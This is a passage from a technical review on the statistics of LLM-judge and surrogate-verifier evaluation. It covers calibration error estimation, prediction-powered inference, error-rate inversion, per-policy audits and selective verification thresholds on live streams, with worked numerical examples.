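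Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove a result that also implies the cube-root rate. They replace each score with the share correct in its bin, using bins with equal numbers of responses, and study the average squared difference between the new scores and c(s). Noise contributes a term of order B/m, and merging different scores contributes one of order 1/B². With the best number of bins, the total is of order m^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem is about recalibrated scores, but a rate for estimating ECE follows from it. If the new scores are within r of c(s) on average, then the average distance between old and new scores is within r of the ECE. Taking the square root of the squared-error rate gives an r of order m^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

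Detecting miscalibration is somewhat easier than measuring it. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that no test can detect every continuous form of miscalibration from a finite sample. But if c(s) can't change too quickly, the smallest detectable error falls as m^(−2/5).

According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), building a predictor with an ECE of at most r takes about r^(−2) labels, whereas measuring the ECE of an existing surrogate to within r takes about r^(−3). Building takes fewer labels because the builder can choose a coarse predictor, such as one that gives every response the sample's pass rate, while anyone measuring a surrogate has to work with the scores it already gives.

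### Fewer errors and more labels

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a preprint, argues that no estimator can beat the cube-root rate. The paper studies the ECE of a model's confidence in its own answers, but the mathematics is the same for a verifier's scores. The lower bound on the worst-case error is of order

(Lε/m)^(1/3),

up to a logarithmic factor. Here ε is the error rate, meaning the share of answers that are wrong, and not the uniform error of the section on thresholds. L is now the most that the gap can change per unit of score. The proof assumes that many of the scores lie near 1 − ε.

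Verdicts vary less when nearly all of them are 1, so a lower error rate makes ECE easier to measure in absolute terms but harder to measure relative to the error rate itself. Setting the expression equal to half the error rate, ε/2, gives m = 8L/ε² labels. With L = 1, this is 3,200 labels for an error rate of 5% and 80,000 for 1%.

Wang applies the formula to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. With an error rate of 0.16 and L of about 1.4, Wang puts the smallest measurable calibration error at about 0.028, compared with 0.006 for accuracy. However, the formula and one of the paper's own tables give 0.025. Both calibration figures are only rough guides, because they are calculated with an unknown constant set to 1. For a single MMLU subject with 250 questions, the same formula with L = 1 gives 0.084.

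Wang also concludes that 65% of the per-subject model rankings on MMLU are noise, but that figure comes from comparing differences in accuracy with the floor for ECE. On the 1,534 professional law questions, for example, a four-point difference in accuracy counts as noise because the ECE floor is 17.5 points, although two standard errors of accuracy on that many questions are only about 2.3 points.

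Choosing which items to label can help. Wang's method uses half of the labels to find the sign of the gap at each score and the other half to average the signed residuals. Knowing the sign avoids the need to take an absolute value, which would inflate the noise, and Wang argues that the error falls as √(ε/m). However, the proof assumes that the gap is near zero only over a narrow range of scores. Limiting how fast the gap changes doesn't guarantee this, because the gap could still be near zero everywhere, so the proof doesn't establish the general theorem. The method worked better in Wang's experiment on MMLU, where the errors for three models were between 0.008 and 0.009 with 2,000 labels.

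### Estimates without labels

Wang claims that any estimate of ECE made without labels has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 when L is at least 1. The proof compares two cases with identical scores, one where the surrogate is calibrated and its ECE is 0, and one where the share correct exceeds the score by 1 everywhere and the ECE is 1. The estimate is the same in both cases, so it is off by at least 1/2 in one of them. But the second case is possible only if every score is 0, since a share correct can't exceed 1.

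A weaker version of the argument works for any set of scores. Without labels, nobody can rule out that all the responses are correct, which would make the ECE 1 minus the mean score, or that all are incorrect, which would make it the mean score. One of these values is at least 1/2, while a calibrated surrogate would have an ECE of 0. An estimate made without labels is the same in every case, so it is off by at least 1/4 in one of them, or by at least 0.45 if the mean score is 0.9.

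Wang's number is too high for most surrogates, but the conclusion that labels are necessary holds unless the developer knows something else about the surrogate. For example, Fu and colleagues could predict accuracy on unlabelled data sets because they had learned from labelled ones. This works only if the unlabelled data resemble the labelled data.

Wang's experiments add little support. They test whether a model's confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap. The abstract reports no significant correlation in 80% of cases, while the results section reports 89% of 14 cases, though no whole number of cases out of 14 gives 89%. Some of the correlations seem to use only three bins, and with so few points, failing to find a significant correlation is weak evidence that there is none.

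### Why measured ECE favours a constant score

The noise in small bins can also make a developer choose the wrong surrogate. When half the responses are correct, a surrogate that scores every response 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, as is the earlier surrogate with evenly spread scores, but only the evenly spread scores help tell correct responses from incorrect ones. With 250 labels and ten bins, the measured ECE averages 0.063 for the informative surrogate and 0.025 for the constant one, which has all its labels in one bin. A surrogate that scores every response 0.52 is miscalibrated, but its measured ECE still averages only 0.030.

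Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give a more extreme example without bins. The true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. A predictor that reports them exactly has one label per score, so the share correct at each score is 0 or 1 and the measured ECE is at least 1/3. A predictor that always reports 0.5 has a measured ECE that shrinks as 1/√m. They also prove that replacing every score with the average score never raises any of the existing calibration measures they consider, whatever the labels are. For binned ECE, this is because splitting a bin never lowers the ECE.

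They call a measure truthful if its expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probabilities. A small change makes binned ECE truthful. For each bin, add up the differences S − Y and square the sum. Then add the squares for all bins and divide by m². If pᵢ is the true probability that response i is correct, the expected result is

(1/m²) × Σ over bins of (Σ (sᵢ − pᵢ))² + (1/m²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

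The first term is zero when the scores equal the true probabilities. The second term is the noise, which is the same whatever scores the predictor reports. Ordinary squared binned ECE divides each bin's square by the bin's size, so its noise term grows with the number of bins, which makes coarse scores look better.

Hartline and colleagues' own measure, the averaged two-bin error, applies this formula with two bins, one on each side of a cut, and averages the result over all cuts from 0 to 1. With 250 labels, its expected value is 0.00067 for the informative surrogate and 0.0010 for the constant 0.5, so the ranking is now correct. Estimating it to within r takes on the order of r^(−2) labels. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) proves that tests based on two other substitutes for ECE, the convolved ECE and the interval calibration error, need more labels than that.

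The averaged two-bin error also limits the pass-rate error. For any cut, the two bins' contributions add up to the mean residual, so the sum of their squares is at least half the square of the mean residual. The absolute mean residual on the sample is therefore at most √(2 × the averaged two-bin error).

In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more than two classes and tested it on versions of an image classifier. When they used 5 bins instead of 2,000, the relation between calibration and predictive quality reversed with the usual binned error but stayed the same with the truthful errors.

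### Estimates that are too low on average

Berta and colleagues designed V-ECE so that small samples don't inflate it. V-ECE splits the labelled responses into five parts. For each part, it fits a recalibration map on the other four and uses the map only to decide whether each score is too low or too high. It then averages Y − S where the score seems too low and S − Y where it seems too high. At each score, the expected result is the size of the gap if the direction is right and minus that size if it is wrong, so the expected V-ECE can't exceed the true ECE. In the three-score example every score is too high, so with the right directions V-ECE is the mean residual with its sign reversed, which is 0.048 on average.

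Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of ECE exists, even for a surrogate that scores every response 0.5. If a share θ of its responses is correct, its ECE is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimator based on m labels is a polynomial in θ, and |θ − 0.5| has a kink at 0.5, so no polynomial equals it.

The tests used 176 binary classifiers, with new labels drawn from a fitted calibration curve so that the true ECE was known. Most estimators that use the same labels for fitting and evaluation were too high in 69–98% of the tests, compared with 13–34% for versions of V-ECE. The default version's median estimate was 84% of the true value. It was no more accurate than ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins, so its main advantage on yes-or-no verdicts is that it is less likely to overestimate calibration error. When noise makes V-ECE negative, as it did in 83 of 528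 tests, it is reported as zero. Zero is always closer to the true ECE than a negative estimate, but replacing negative estimates with zero can raise the average slightly above the true ECE.

A high V-ECE is good evidence that a surrogate is miscalibrated, but a low V-ECE doesn't guarantee an accurate pass rate, because such a guarantee requires an upper limit on ECE.

### A bound for a recalibrated verifier

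Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, derive an upper limit for GLEAN, their verifier for AI agents that diagnose patients. An LLM judge rates how well each step follows clinical guidelines, and logistic regression turns the accumulated ratings into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. The limit applies to the average squared difference between this probability and the true one, given everything the agent did. It has three terms:

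- The first is twice the average squared error from summarising the agent's whole record as a single number. The published formula squares this quantity a second time, which makes the limit too low.
- The second depends on how far the true relation between ratings and correctness departs from a logistic curve.
- The third is the error from fitting the curve to m labels, which falls roughly as m^(−1/2).

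More labels reduce only the third term. The ECE is at most the square root of the whole expression, so the contribution from fitting falls as m^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many labels. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fitting a simple logistic curve may take far fewer. Wang notes that if the gap follows a curve with a fixed number of parameters, the error in ECE falls as 1/√m.

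Zhang and colleagues measured Brier scores below 0.10 for three diseases. A Brier score of 0.10 guarantees only that the pass-rate error is at most 0.32, by the inequality in the second section.

### Measuring the mean residual instead

The mean residual and the Brier score are averages of one number per labelled response, so they need no bins or assumptions about the shape of c(s). Their standard errors fall as 1/√m, so halving them takes four times as many labels.

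The table shows what to expect for the calibrated surrogate with evenly spread scores. The ranges are two standard errors on either side. The last row uses Wang's formula with L = 1, an error rate of 0.5 and the unknown constant set to 1.

| Measure | True value | 250 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean residual | 0 | −0.052 to 0.052 | −0.016 to 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.142 to 0.192 | 0.159 to 0.175 |
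| Binned ECE with ten bins, average result | 0 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Wang's floor for the error in ECE | | 0.126 | 0.058 |

The mean residual is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a developer can estimate its standard error from the same sample. The binned ECE is too high here, and a developer can't tell from that number alone how much of it is noise or how much real error averages out within the bins. Getting two standard errors of the mean residual down to 0.01 takes about 6,700 labels, while Wang's formula gives 500,000 labels for an error of 0.01 in ECE.

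Someone who needs only the pass rate should therefore measure the mean residual rather than ECE. For the three-score surrogate, 250 labels would typically give a mean residual of −0.048 with a margin of error of 0.045, barely enough to show that the scores are too high. With 2,500 labels, the margin is 0.014.

The error in the estimated precision of an accepted set is likewise the mean residual among the accepted responses, so the developer can estimate it by labeling a sample of those responses, without binning the scores. ECE is more useful when several people will apply different thresholds to the same scores, because it limits the average loss from miscalibration at all of those thresholds.

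A developer can also correct the estimated pass rate by adding the mean residual to the average score of a larger unlabelled sample. This gives an unbiased estimate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains for judges that answer only yes or no.

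## Evaluation studies: correcting a pass rate with a small labelled sample

A developer can use a few hundred audit labels to remove most of the bias from a surrogate's estimate of the pass rate on thousands of responses. One method estimates the surrogate's false-accept and false-reject rates and uses them to correct the share of responses it accepts. Another method, prediction-powered inference, is the mean-residual correction from the end of the previous section. It usually gives the more precise estimate, but it becomes biased if the labelled responses have a different pass rate from the rest.

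### Inverting the two error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an LLM judge that accepts 90% of correct responses (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). Sensitivity is one minus the false-reject rate, and specificity is one minus the false-accept rate. If half of the responses are correct, the judge accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 of all responses, so the raw pass rate is ten percentage points too high.

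For a true pass rate π, this judge accepts a share 0.3 + 0.6π. The raw figure is too high when π is below 0.75 and too low when π is above it. Differences between models therefore shrink, as in the second section. In general,

share accepted = (1 − specificity) + J × π,

where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is Youden's index, a common measure of how well a test separates two groups. Solving for π gives

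π = (share accepted − (1 − specificity))/J.

In the example, the corrected pass rate is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, using human labels to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

The formula fails as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, because J then approaches zero. A judge with J = 0 accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, so the share it accepts contains no information about π. When J is small, the division magnifies every sampling error. An error of 0.01 in the share accepted becomes 0.017 when J is 0.6 and 0.1 when J is 0.1. With n unlabelled responses and a labelled sample of m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

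[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − π)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + π² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²,

where A is the share accepted, q₀ the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity.

For the judge in the example, with 1,000 unlabelled responses and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. Ignoring the judge and reporting the pass rate on 200 random labelled responses would give a standard error of 3.5 points. Even unlimited judge verdicts would reduce the 5.2 points only to 4.6, because the judge's error rates would still be estimated from 200 labels.

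Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction is more precise only for pass rates between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

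In simulations with the example judge, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw figure almost never contained it, except at a few values of π. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a related hypothesis test that uses a judge's two estimated error rates to limit the risk of a false positive.

### Adding the mean residual

Suppose a developer has m labelled responses and n unlabelled ones, both random samples from the same source. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the pass rate as

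(average of S over the unlabelled responses) + (average of Y − S over the labelled ones).

The first average has expected value E[S] and the second has E[Y] − E[S]. Their sum is E[Y], however badly calibrated the surrogate is. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

variance = Var(S)/n + Var(Y − S)/m.

When n is large, the second term dominates. Var(Y − S) equals the Brier score, which is the mean squared residual, minus the square of the mean residual. For the three-score surrogate from the first section, this is 0.1316 − 0.048² = 0.129. The variance of Y is 0.248, so with plenty of unlabelled responses, PPI needs about half as many labels as estimating the pass rate from labels alone to the same precision. Neither PPI nor this calculation requires an estimate of the ECE, which would take far more labels.

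If the surrogate is poor, its scores can add more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives them a weight λ:

(average of Y, labelled) + λ × (average of S, unlabelled − average of S, labelled).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the surrogate. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two averages of S have the same expected value. The estimate has the lowest variance when λ = n/(n + m) × Cov(Y, S)/Var(S). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that error-rate inversion is also a special case, with λ = 1/J.

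The table compares the methods on one scale, using the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a true pass rate of 0.5, 200 random labels and 1,000 unlabelled responses. The last column gives the bias if the pass rate in the labelled sample is 0.6 instead of 0.5 and the judge's error rates stay the same.

| Method | λ | Standard error | Bias from the unrepresentative sample |
|---|---|---|---|
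| Labels only | 0 | 3.5 points | 10.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.52 | 2.9 points | 6.9 points |
| PPI | 1 | 3.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Error-rate inversion | 1.67 | 5.2 points | 0 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that the order of the last three standard errors holds in large samples for any imperfect 0/1 judge with a positive J. They also derived an efficient estimator, which has the lowest possible large-sample variance. It scores each response by the share of labelled responses with the same verdict that are correct, which in the example is about 0.75 for accepted responses and 0.125 for rejected ones. It then averages these scores over all responses and adds the mean residual on the labelled ones. For 0/1 verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is just as precise. The efficient estimator is more precise when the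 judge gives graded scores whose relation to the truth is curved, because the single weight in PPI++ can only make a linear correction.

In simulations with 2,000 responses, 1% to 10% of them labelled, PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, error-rate inversion gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

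Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots, using 414 to 494 human votes per pair, with a random tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The two judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27–0.30 wide for PPI++ and the efficient estimator, 0.35–0.44 for PPI and 0.76–0.96 for error-rate inversion. But the usual formula applied to the 41 to 49 labels alone gives a width of about 0.23 to 0.26, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

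How much a judge can improve the estimate depends on its squared correlation with the reference, ρ². With unlimited unlabelled responses, the PPI++ estimate has 1 − ρ² times the variance of an estimate from the labels alone. In the example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels with the judge give the same precision as 320 without it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At those two thresholds, 100 labels with the judge are equivalent to about 167 and 125 without it. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

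Arawjo also found that high agreement with people doesn't make raw scores safe for significance tests. For many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge's scores have little noise.

The last column of the table gives the main reason to use error-rate inversion. If the labelled sample's pass rate differs from the true one by d, the bias is (1 − λJ) × d, which is zero only when λ = 1/J. Lee and colleagues point out that people often collect a labelled set in advance to study the judge's mistakes, so its pass rate may well differ from that of later responses. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI also assumes that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results.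 Some newer versions of PPI allow the choice to depend on them.

### When a correction makes a comparison worse

Error-rate inversion also appears to save labels, because a developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every model, if they don't depend on which model is being judged. Fiedler tested this on biology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. The table shows the estimated difference in biology accuracy between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The true difference is +4.8.

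| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Inversion, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction widens its lead. When both models have the same assumed error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Because J is between 0 and 1, dividing by it enlarges the difference without changing its sign.

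The assumption was badly wrong here. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, they were 0.18 and 0.53. Dividing each judge's raw difference by its J on Qwen's answers gives almost exactly the shared estimate in the table.

The PPI++ estimate had the right sign but overstated the difference. When Fiedler doubled the number of labels, the intervals for both judges excluded the true value. With such weak judges, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled sample, so an unrepresentative sample may explain why both intervals missed.

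In mathematics, the true difference between the two models was only +0.3 points. The intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, so sharing the correction between models looked reasonable. However, the shared correction gave differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero, while PPI++ gave −0.9 and −0.8. A comparison between similar models can therefore be wrong even if the error rates pass a check.

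Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference in J between models, and confidence intervals for both. If J is low or differs a lot between models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator with the best result. Checking J for every model requires labels for every model, so sharing avoids much less labelling.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

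With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by maximum likelihood, choosing the pass rate π, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed verdicts most probable. A labelled response that is correct and accepted contributes the probability π × sensitivity, and the other three combinations have similar terms. An unlabelled response contributes only the probability of the judge's verdict. Without further restrictions, the resulting estimate is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

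Shen and colleagues add limits on the two error rates. They compute a 75% credible interval for each rate from the labelled sample and require the fitted rate to stay inside it. The intervals narrow as labels accumulate.

Their theory covers the simpler case where the developer fixes both rates at single values. If the values are exactly right, the standard error in the 200-label example falls from 2.9 to 2.1 points. But if the assumed false-reject rate is off by 5 points, the estimate shifts by about 2.7 points, which more than cancels the gain. More data doesn't remove this bias, so fixed rates help most when labels are scarce.

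On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method with intervals reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 5% in typical error. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, or about 16% in typical error. Both estimates have a small bias, and the theory doesn't cover using the same labels to set the intervals and fit the model.

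### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a correction for graded scores on five chatbot set-ups, which they call policies. Each policy answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena:

- The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt.
- The clone was the same model and prompt with a different random seed.
- The premium policy was the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
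- A fourth policy was the base model with a different system prompt.
- The adversarial policy was the base model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 was the reference. GPT-5 used the same instructions and cost about 16 times as much per rating. Both models rated each response from 0 to 100, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so Y in this study is graded too.

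The method first uses isotonic regression, as in the E-valuator tests, to fit a curve from the judge's scores to the reference ratings on a labelled sample. This makes the average recalibrated score on that sample equal the average reference rating. A second version also uses response length, because LLM judges often favour long answers. The method then averages the recalibrated scores over all responses and adds the mean residual on the labelled ones. It computes each residual using a curve fitted without that response. The resulting estimator has the same form as Chen and colleagues' efficient estimator.

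Landesberg and Narayan varied the number of prompts and the share that were labelled, using 50 random seeds for each setting. The 95% intervals around the raw averages contained the reference average 0% of the time, because they allowed for sampling noise but not bias. Recalibration reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023, but intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the reference average only 15–52% of the time. Refitting the curve on many resampled data sets and adding the mean residual raised this coverage to about 95%. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the variance.

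With about 5,000 prompts and 5% of the labels, the method put 99% of policy pairs in the right order. Scoring all five policies this way cost about a fourteenth as much as having GPT-5 rate everything, not counting any audits. Across all settings, its average ranking accuracy was 94%, compared with 91% for the raw scores, so recalibration improved the estimated ratings much more than the ranking. The ranking was fairly easy, since four of the ten pairs included the adversarial policy.

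Landesberg and Narayan derive how to divide a budget between scores and labels. If the variance is a/n + b/m, and a score costs s and a label costs t, the best ratio of labels to scores is

m/n = √(s/t × b/a).

In their data, s/t was about 1/16 and b/a was 0.45, which gives a ratio of about 17%. Labelling only 5% therefore cost less in total, but the same money could have been spent in a way that gave a more precise estimate.

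They also tried to evaluate the other policies without generating new answers, by giving more weight to base-policy answers that another policy would probably write. This ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, and 47% after they stabilised the weights, which is no better than guessing. The base policy rarely wrote answers typical of the others, so there were few suitable answers to give more weight to.

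In a separate test on 9,999 human preference votes, the method's intervals were about nine times narrower than those from error-rate inversion. But when Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of wins in the labelled sample from about 51% to 30% or 70%, their method was off by 0.14, while the bias of error-rate inversion stayed below 0.01. The table of weights shows the same trade-off.

### An audit for each policy

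A calibration curve fitted on one policy's answers may be wrong for another's, even on identical prompts, because a judge can overrate a particular style. Landesberg and Narayan therefore audit each policy separately, by obtaining reference ratings for a sample of its answers and testing whether the mean residual after recalibration is zero. If it isn't, the developer has to recalibrate on that policy or stop reporting its average rating.

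The clone, the premium policy and the policy with a different prompt passed. The adversarial policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the recalibrated scores overstated its quality by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. According to Landesberg and Narayan, it still ranked below the others, so only its estimated rating was unusable.

Such a large error is easy to detect, but an audit with 100 labels would often miss a bias of 0.03 if the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, because its standard error would be 0.02. Errors of opposite sign in different groups of prompts can also cancel, leaving a mean residual of zero.

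The audit found a subtler problem in a second experiment, which used 257 short programming problems with unit tests as the ground truth. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the recalibrated scores for its own programs were too generous, with a mean residual of −0.065. A deliberately bad policy also failed the audit, with a mean residual of −0.280. For the two policies that passed, recalibration with 97 labels cut the typical error from 0.048 to 0.033.

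However, the judge in that experiment barely distinguished working code from broken code, with a J of about 0.05. The two policies had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, almost the same as the base policy's 87.4%. Using the base policy's pass rate on 97 labelled programs as the estimate would have given a typical error of about 0.034, so nearly all of the improvement came from the labels.

Landesberg and Narayan distribute the method as a Python library, cje-eval. In the main experiment, the 95% coverage is for GPT-5's average rating, which may differ from the average human rating. The judge and the reference were also models from the same company with identical instructions, so human ratings could be harder to predict than GPT-5's. They recommend using 50 to 200 labels for each audit and repeating the audit regularly in case the relation between scores and ratings changes.

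## Algorithms and experiments on a live stream

On a live stream, responses arrive one after another, and the model, the prompts or the surrogate may change over time. A developer learns whether a response is correct only if it goes to the reference verifier, so when a threshold has become too low, the surrogate can keep accepting incorrect responses without anyone noticing. Random audits reveal such errors regardless of what changed, but the guarantees based on these audits are loose until the stream contains thousands of incorrect responses.

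### Estimating the mean residual from random audits

Suppose the developer audits response i with probability qᵢ. This probability can depend on the score and on earlier results, but not on the response's own verdict. Let Oᵢ be 1 if the developer audits the response and 0 otherwise. The estimated mean residual over n responses is

(1/n) × Σ (Oᵢ/qᵢ) × (Yᵢ − Sᵢ).

Unaudited responses contribute zero, so their verdicts aren't needed. If every qᵢ is above zero, Oᵢ/qᵢ has an expected value of 1, because Oᵢ equals 1 with probability qᵢ. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the true mean residual of these n responses. This is true even if the source changes with every response, because the only randomness in the argument is the developer's choice of what to audit. Adding the estimate to the average score corrects the estimated pass rate, as in prediction-powered inference.

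If every response has the same audit probability q, the standard error is

√(Brier × (1 − q)/(qn)).

Auditing 5% of 20,000 responses gives about 1,000 labels. If the residuals have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the Brier score is about 0.09 and the standard error of the mean residual is about 0.009. For the three-score surrogate from the first section, the standard error is 0.011, so a mean residual of −0.048 would be easy to detect.

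Checking only doubtful responses is a poor substitute. Suppose the developer checks every response with a score of 0.5 and audits 2% of the rest. This takes about 4,320 checks instead of 1,000, but the standard error rises to 0.014 because only about 320 checks fall on the 80% of responses that score 0.1 or 0.9. Without those 320 checks, the developer would measure only the middle group's residual, −0.10, which is twice the true figure.

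The estimate also averages over the whole period. The latest 2,000 responses include only about 100 audits, so their mean residual has a standard error of about 0.03. Detecting a small change quickly therefore requires a higher audit rate.

### When an old ECE still applies

A developer may hope to reuse an ECE measured before the source changed. This works if only the mix of scores has changed and the share correct at each score, c(s), is the same as before. Let w(s) be the density ratio, which is how many times as common the score s is in the new source as in the old one. Then

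new ECE = E[w(S) × |c(S) − S|] ≤ (largest w) × old ECE,

where the average is over the old source. Suppose the three-score surrogate now gives 20% of responses a score of 0.1, 60% a score of 0.5 and 20% a score of 0.9. The largest ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the new ECE is at most 3 × 0.048 = 0.144. The actual value is 0.074. If the new source produces scores that never occurred before, the ratio is infinite and there is no limit.

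If c(s) changes, an ECE measured before the change no longer gives a valid bound. For example, a surrogate that scores every response 0.9 has an ECE of 0 when 90% of the responses are correct and 0.9 when none are, even though its scores are the same in both cases.

Less extreme changes can also break the bound. Suppose the prompts get harder and the pass rate falls from 45.2% to 20%, while correct and incorrect responses each keep their old distribution of scores. Among responses scored 0.9, the share that are correct then falls from 85% to 63%. The largest density ratio is only 1.38, so the bound based on the old ECE would be 0.066, but the new ECE is 0.175. Error-rate inversion, described in the previous section, assumes this kind of change. When the pass rate changes, a developer generally can't assume that both the surrogate's error rates and its calibration are stable.

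### Calibration when every outcome is revealed

A classical theory of calibration covers streams that change arbitrarily. In each round, a forecaster announces a probability while an opponent chooses the outcome, then each sees the other's choice. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that the forecaster can drive the expected ECE towards zero whatever the opponent does. Over T rounds, the forecaster can keep it to at most order T^(−1/3).

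This is possible only because the forecaster chooses at random, as *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains. If the opponent could predict the forecast, it could pick 1 whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the gap would be at least 0.5 at every forecast. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan et al., 2024) was the first paper to improve on Foster and Vohra's rate, though only by a small unspecified amount. It also proved that no forecaster can guarantee a rate faster than about T^(−0.456).

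The theory doesn't help much with surrogate verifiers because the forecaster has to see the outcome in every round. A developer would need a reference verdict on every response, which would make the surrogate unnecessary. The theory's guarantee also applies to a long-run average of the forecaster's own probabilities, which replace the surrogate's scores.

### Two thresholds, with checks in between

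In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues introduced Selective Strong Verification (SSV), which obtains reference verdicts for only part of the stream. They first assume a fixed source and a calibrated surrogate, and work out the developer's best rule for accepting a response, rejecting it or sending it to the reference verifier.

Let the cost of one reference check be 1, the cost of a wrong acceptance a and the cost of a wrong rejection b. For a response with score s, accepting costs a(1 − s) on average and rejecting costs bs. Choosing the cheapest option gives two thresholds:

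- Reject if s is below 1/b.
- Check if s is from 1/b to 1 − 1/a.
- Accept if s is above 1 − 1/a.

If 1/b is larger than 1 − 1/a, checking is never worthwhile, and the rule has a single threshold at a/(a + b), the same form as L/(P + L) in the first section. The theorem assigns penalty weights to the false-accept and false-reject rates. Dividing those weights by the shares of incorrect and correct responses, respectively, gives a and b.

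For example, if a check has a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance a loss of 8 and a wrong rejection a loss of 4, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.875. With the three-score surrogate, responses that score 0.1 would be rejected, those that score 0.5 checked and those that score 0.9 accepted. If the scores were calibrated, the average loss would be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 per response, compared with 1 for checking everything. But only 85% of the responses with a score of 0.9 are correct, so accepting one has an expected loss of 8 × 0.15 = 1.2, which is more than the loss of 1 for checking it.

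A calibrated surrogate doesn't necessarily reduce the number of checks. If it gave every response the overall pass rate, 0.452, it would be calibrated, but the developer would still have to check everything at these costs. Such a surrogate lacks what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, which means that scores are often close to 0 or 1. The average cost of the best rule is E[min(1, a(1 − S), bS)], so a calibrated surrogate saves money only on responses whose scores fall outside the middle zone.

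### How SSV moves its thresholds

On a live stream, SSV doesn't assume that the surrogate is calibrated. The developer sets target rates for false accepts (α) and false rejects (β), and SSV adjusts its acceptance and rejection thresholds after each reference check. It checks every response that scores between the two thresholds. It accepts most responses above the acceptance threshold and rejects most below the rejection threshold, checking a random few in each group.

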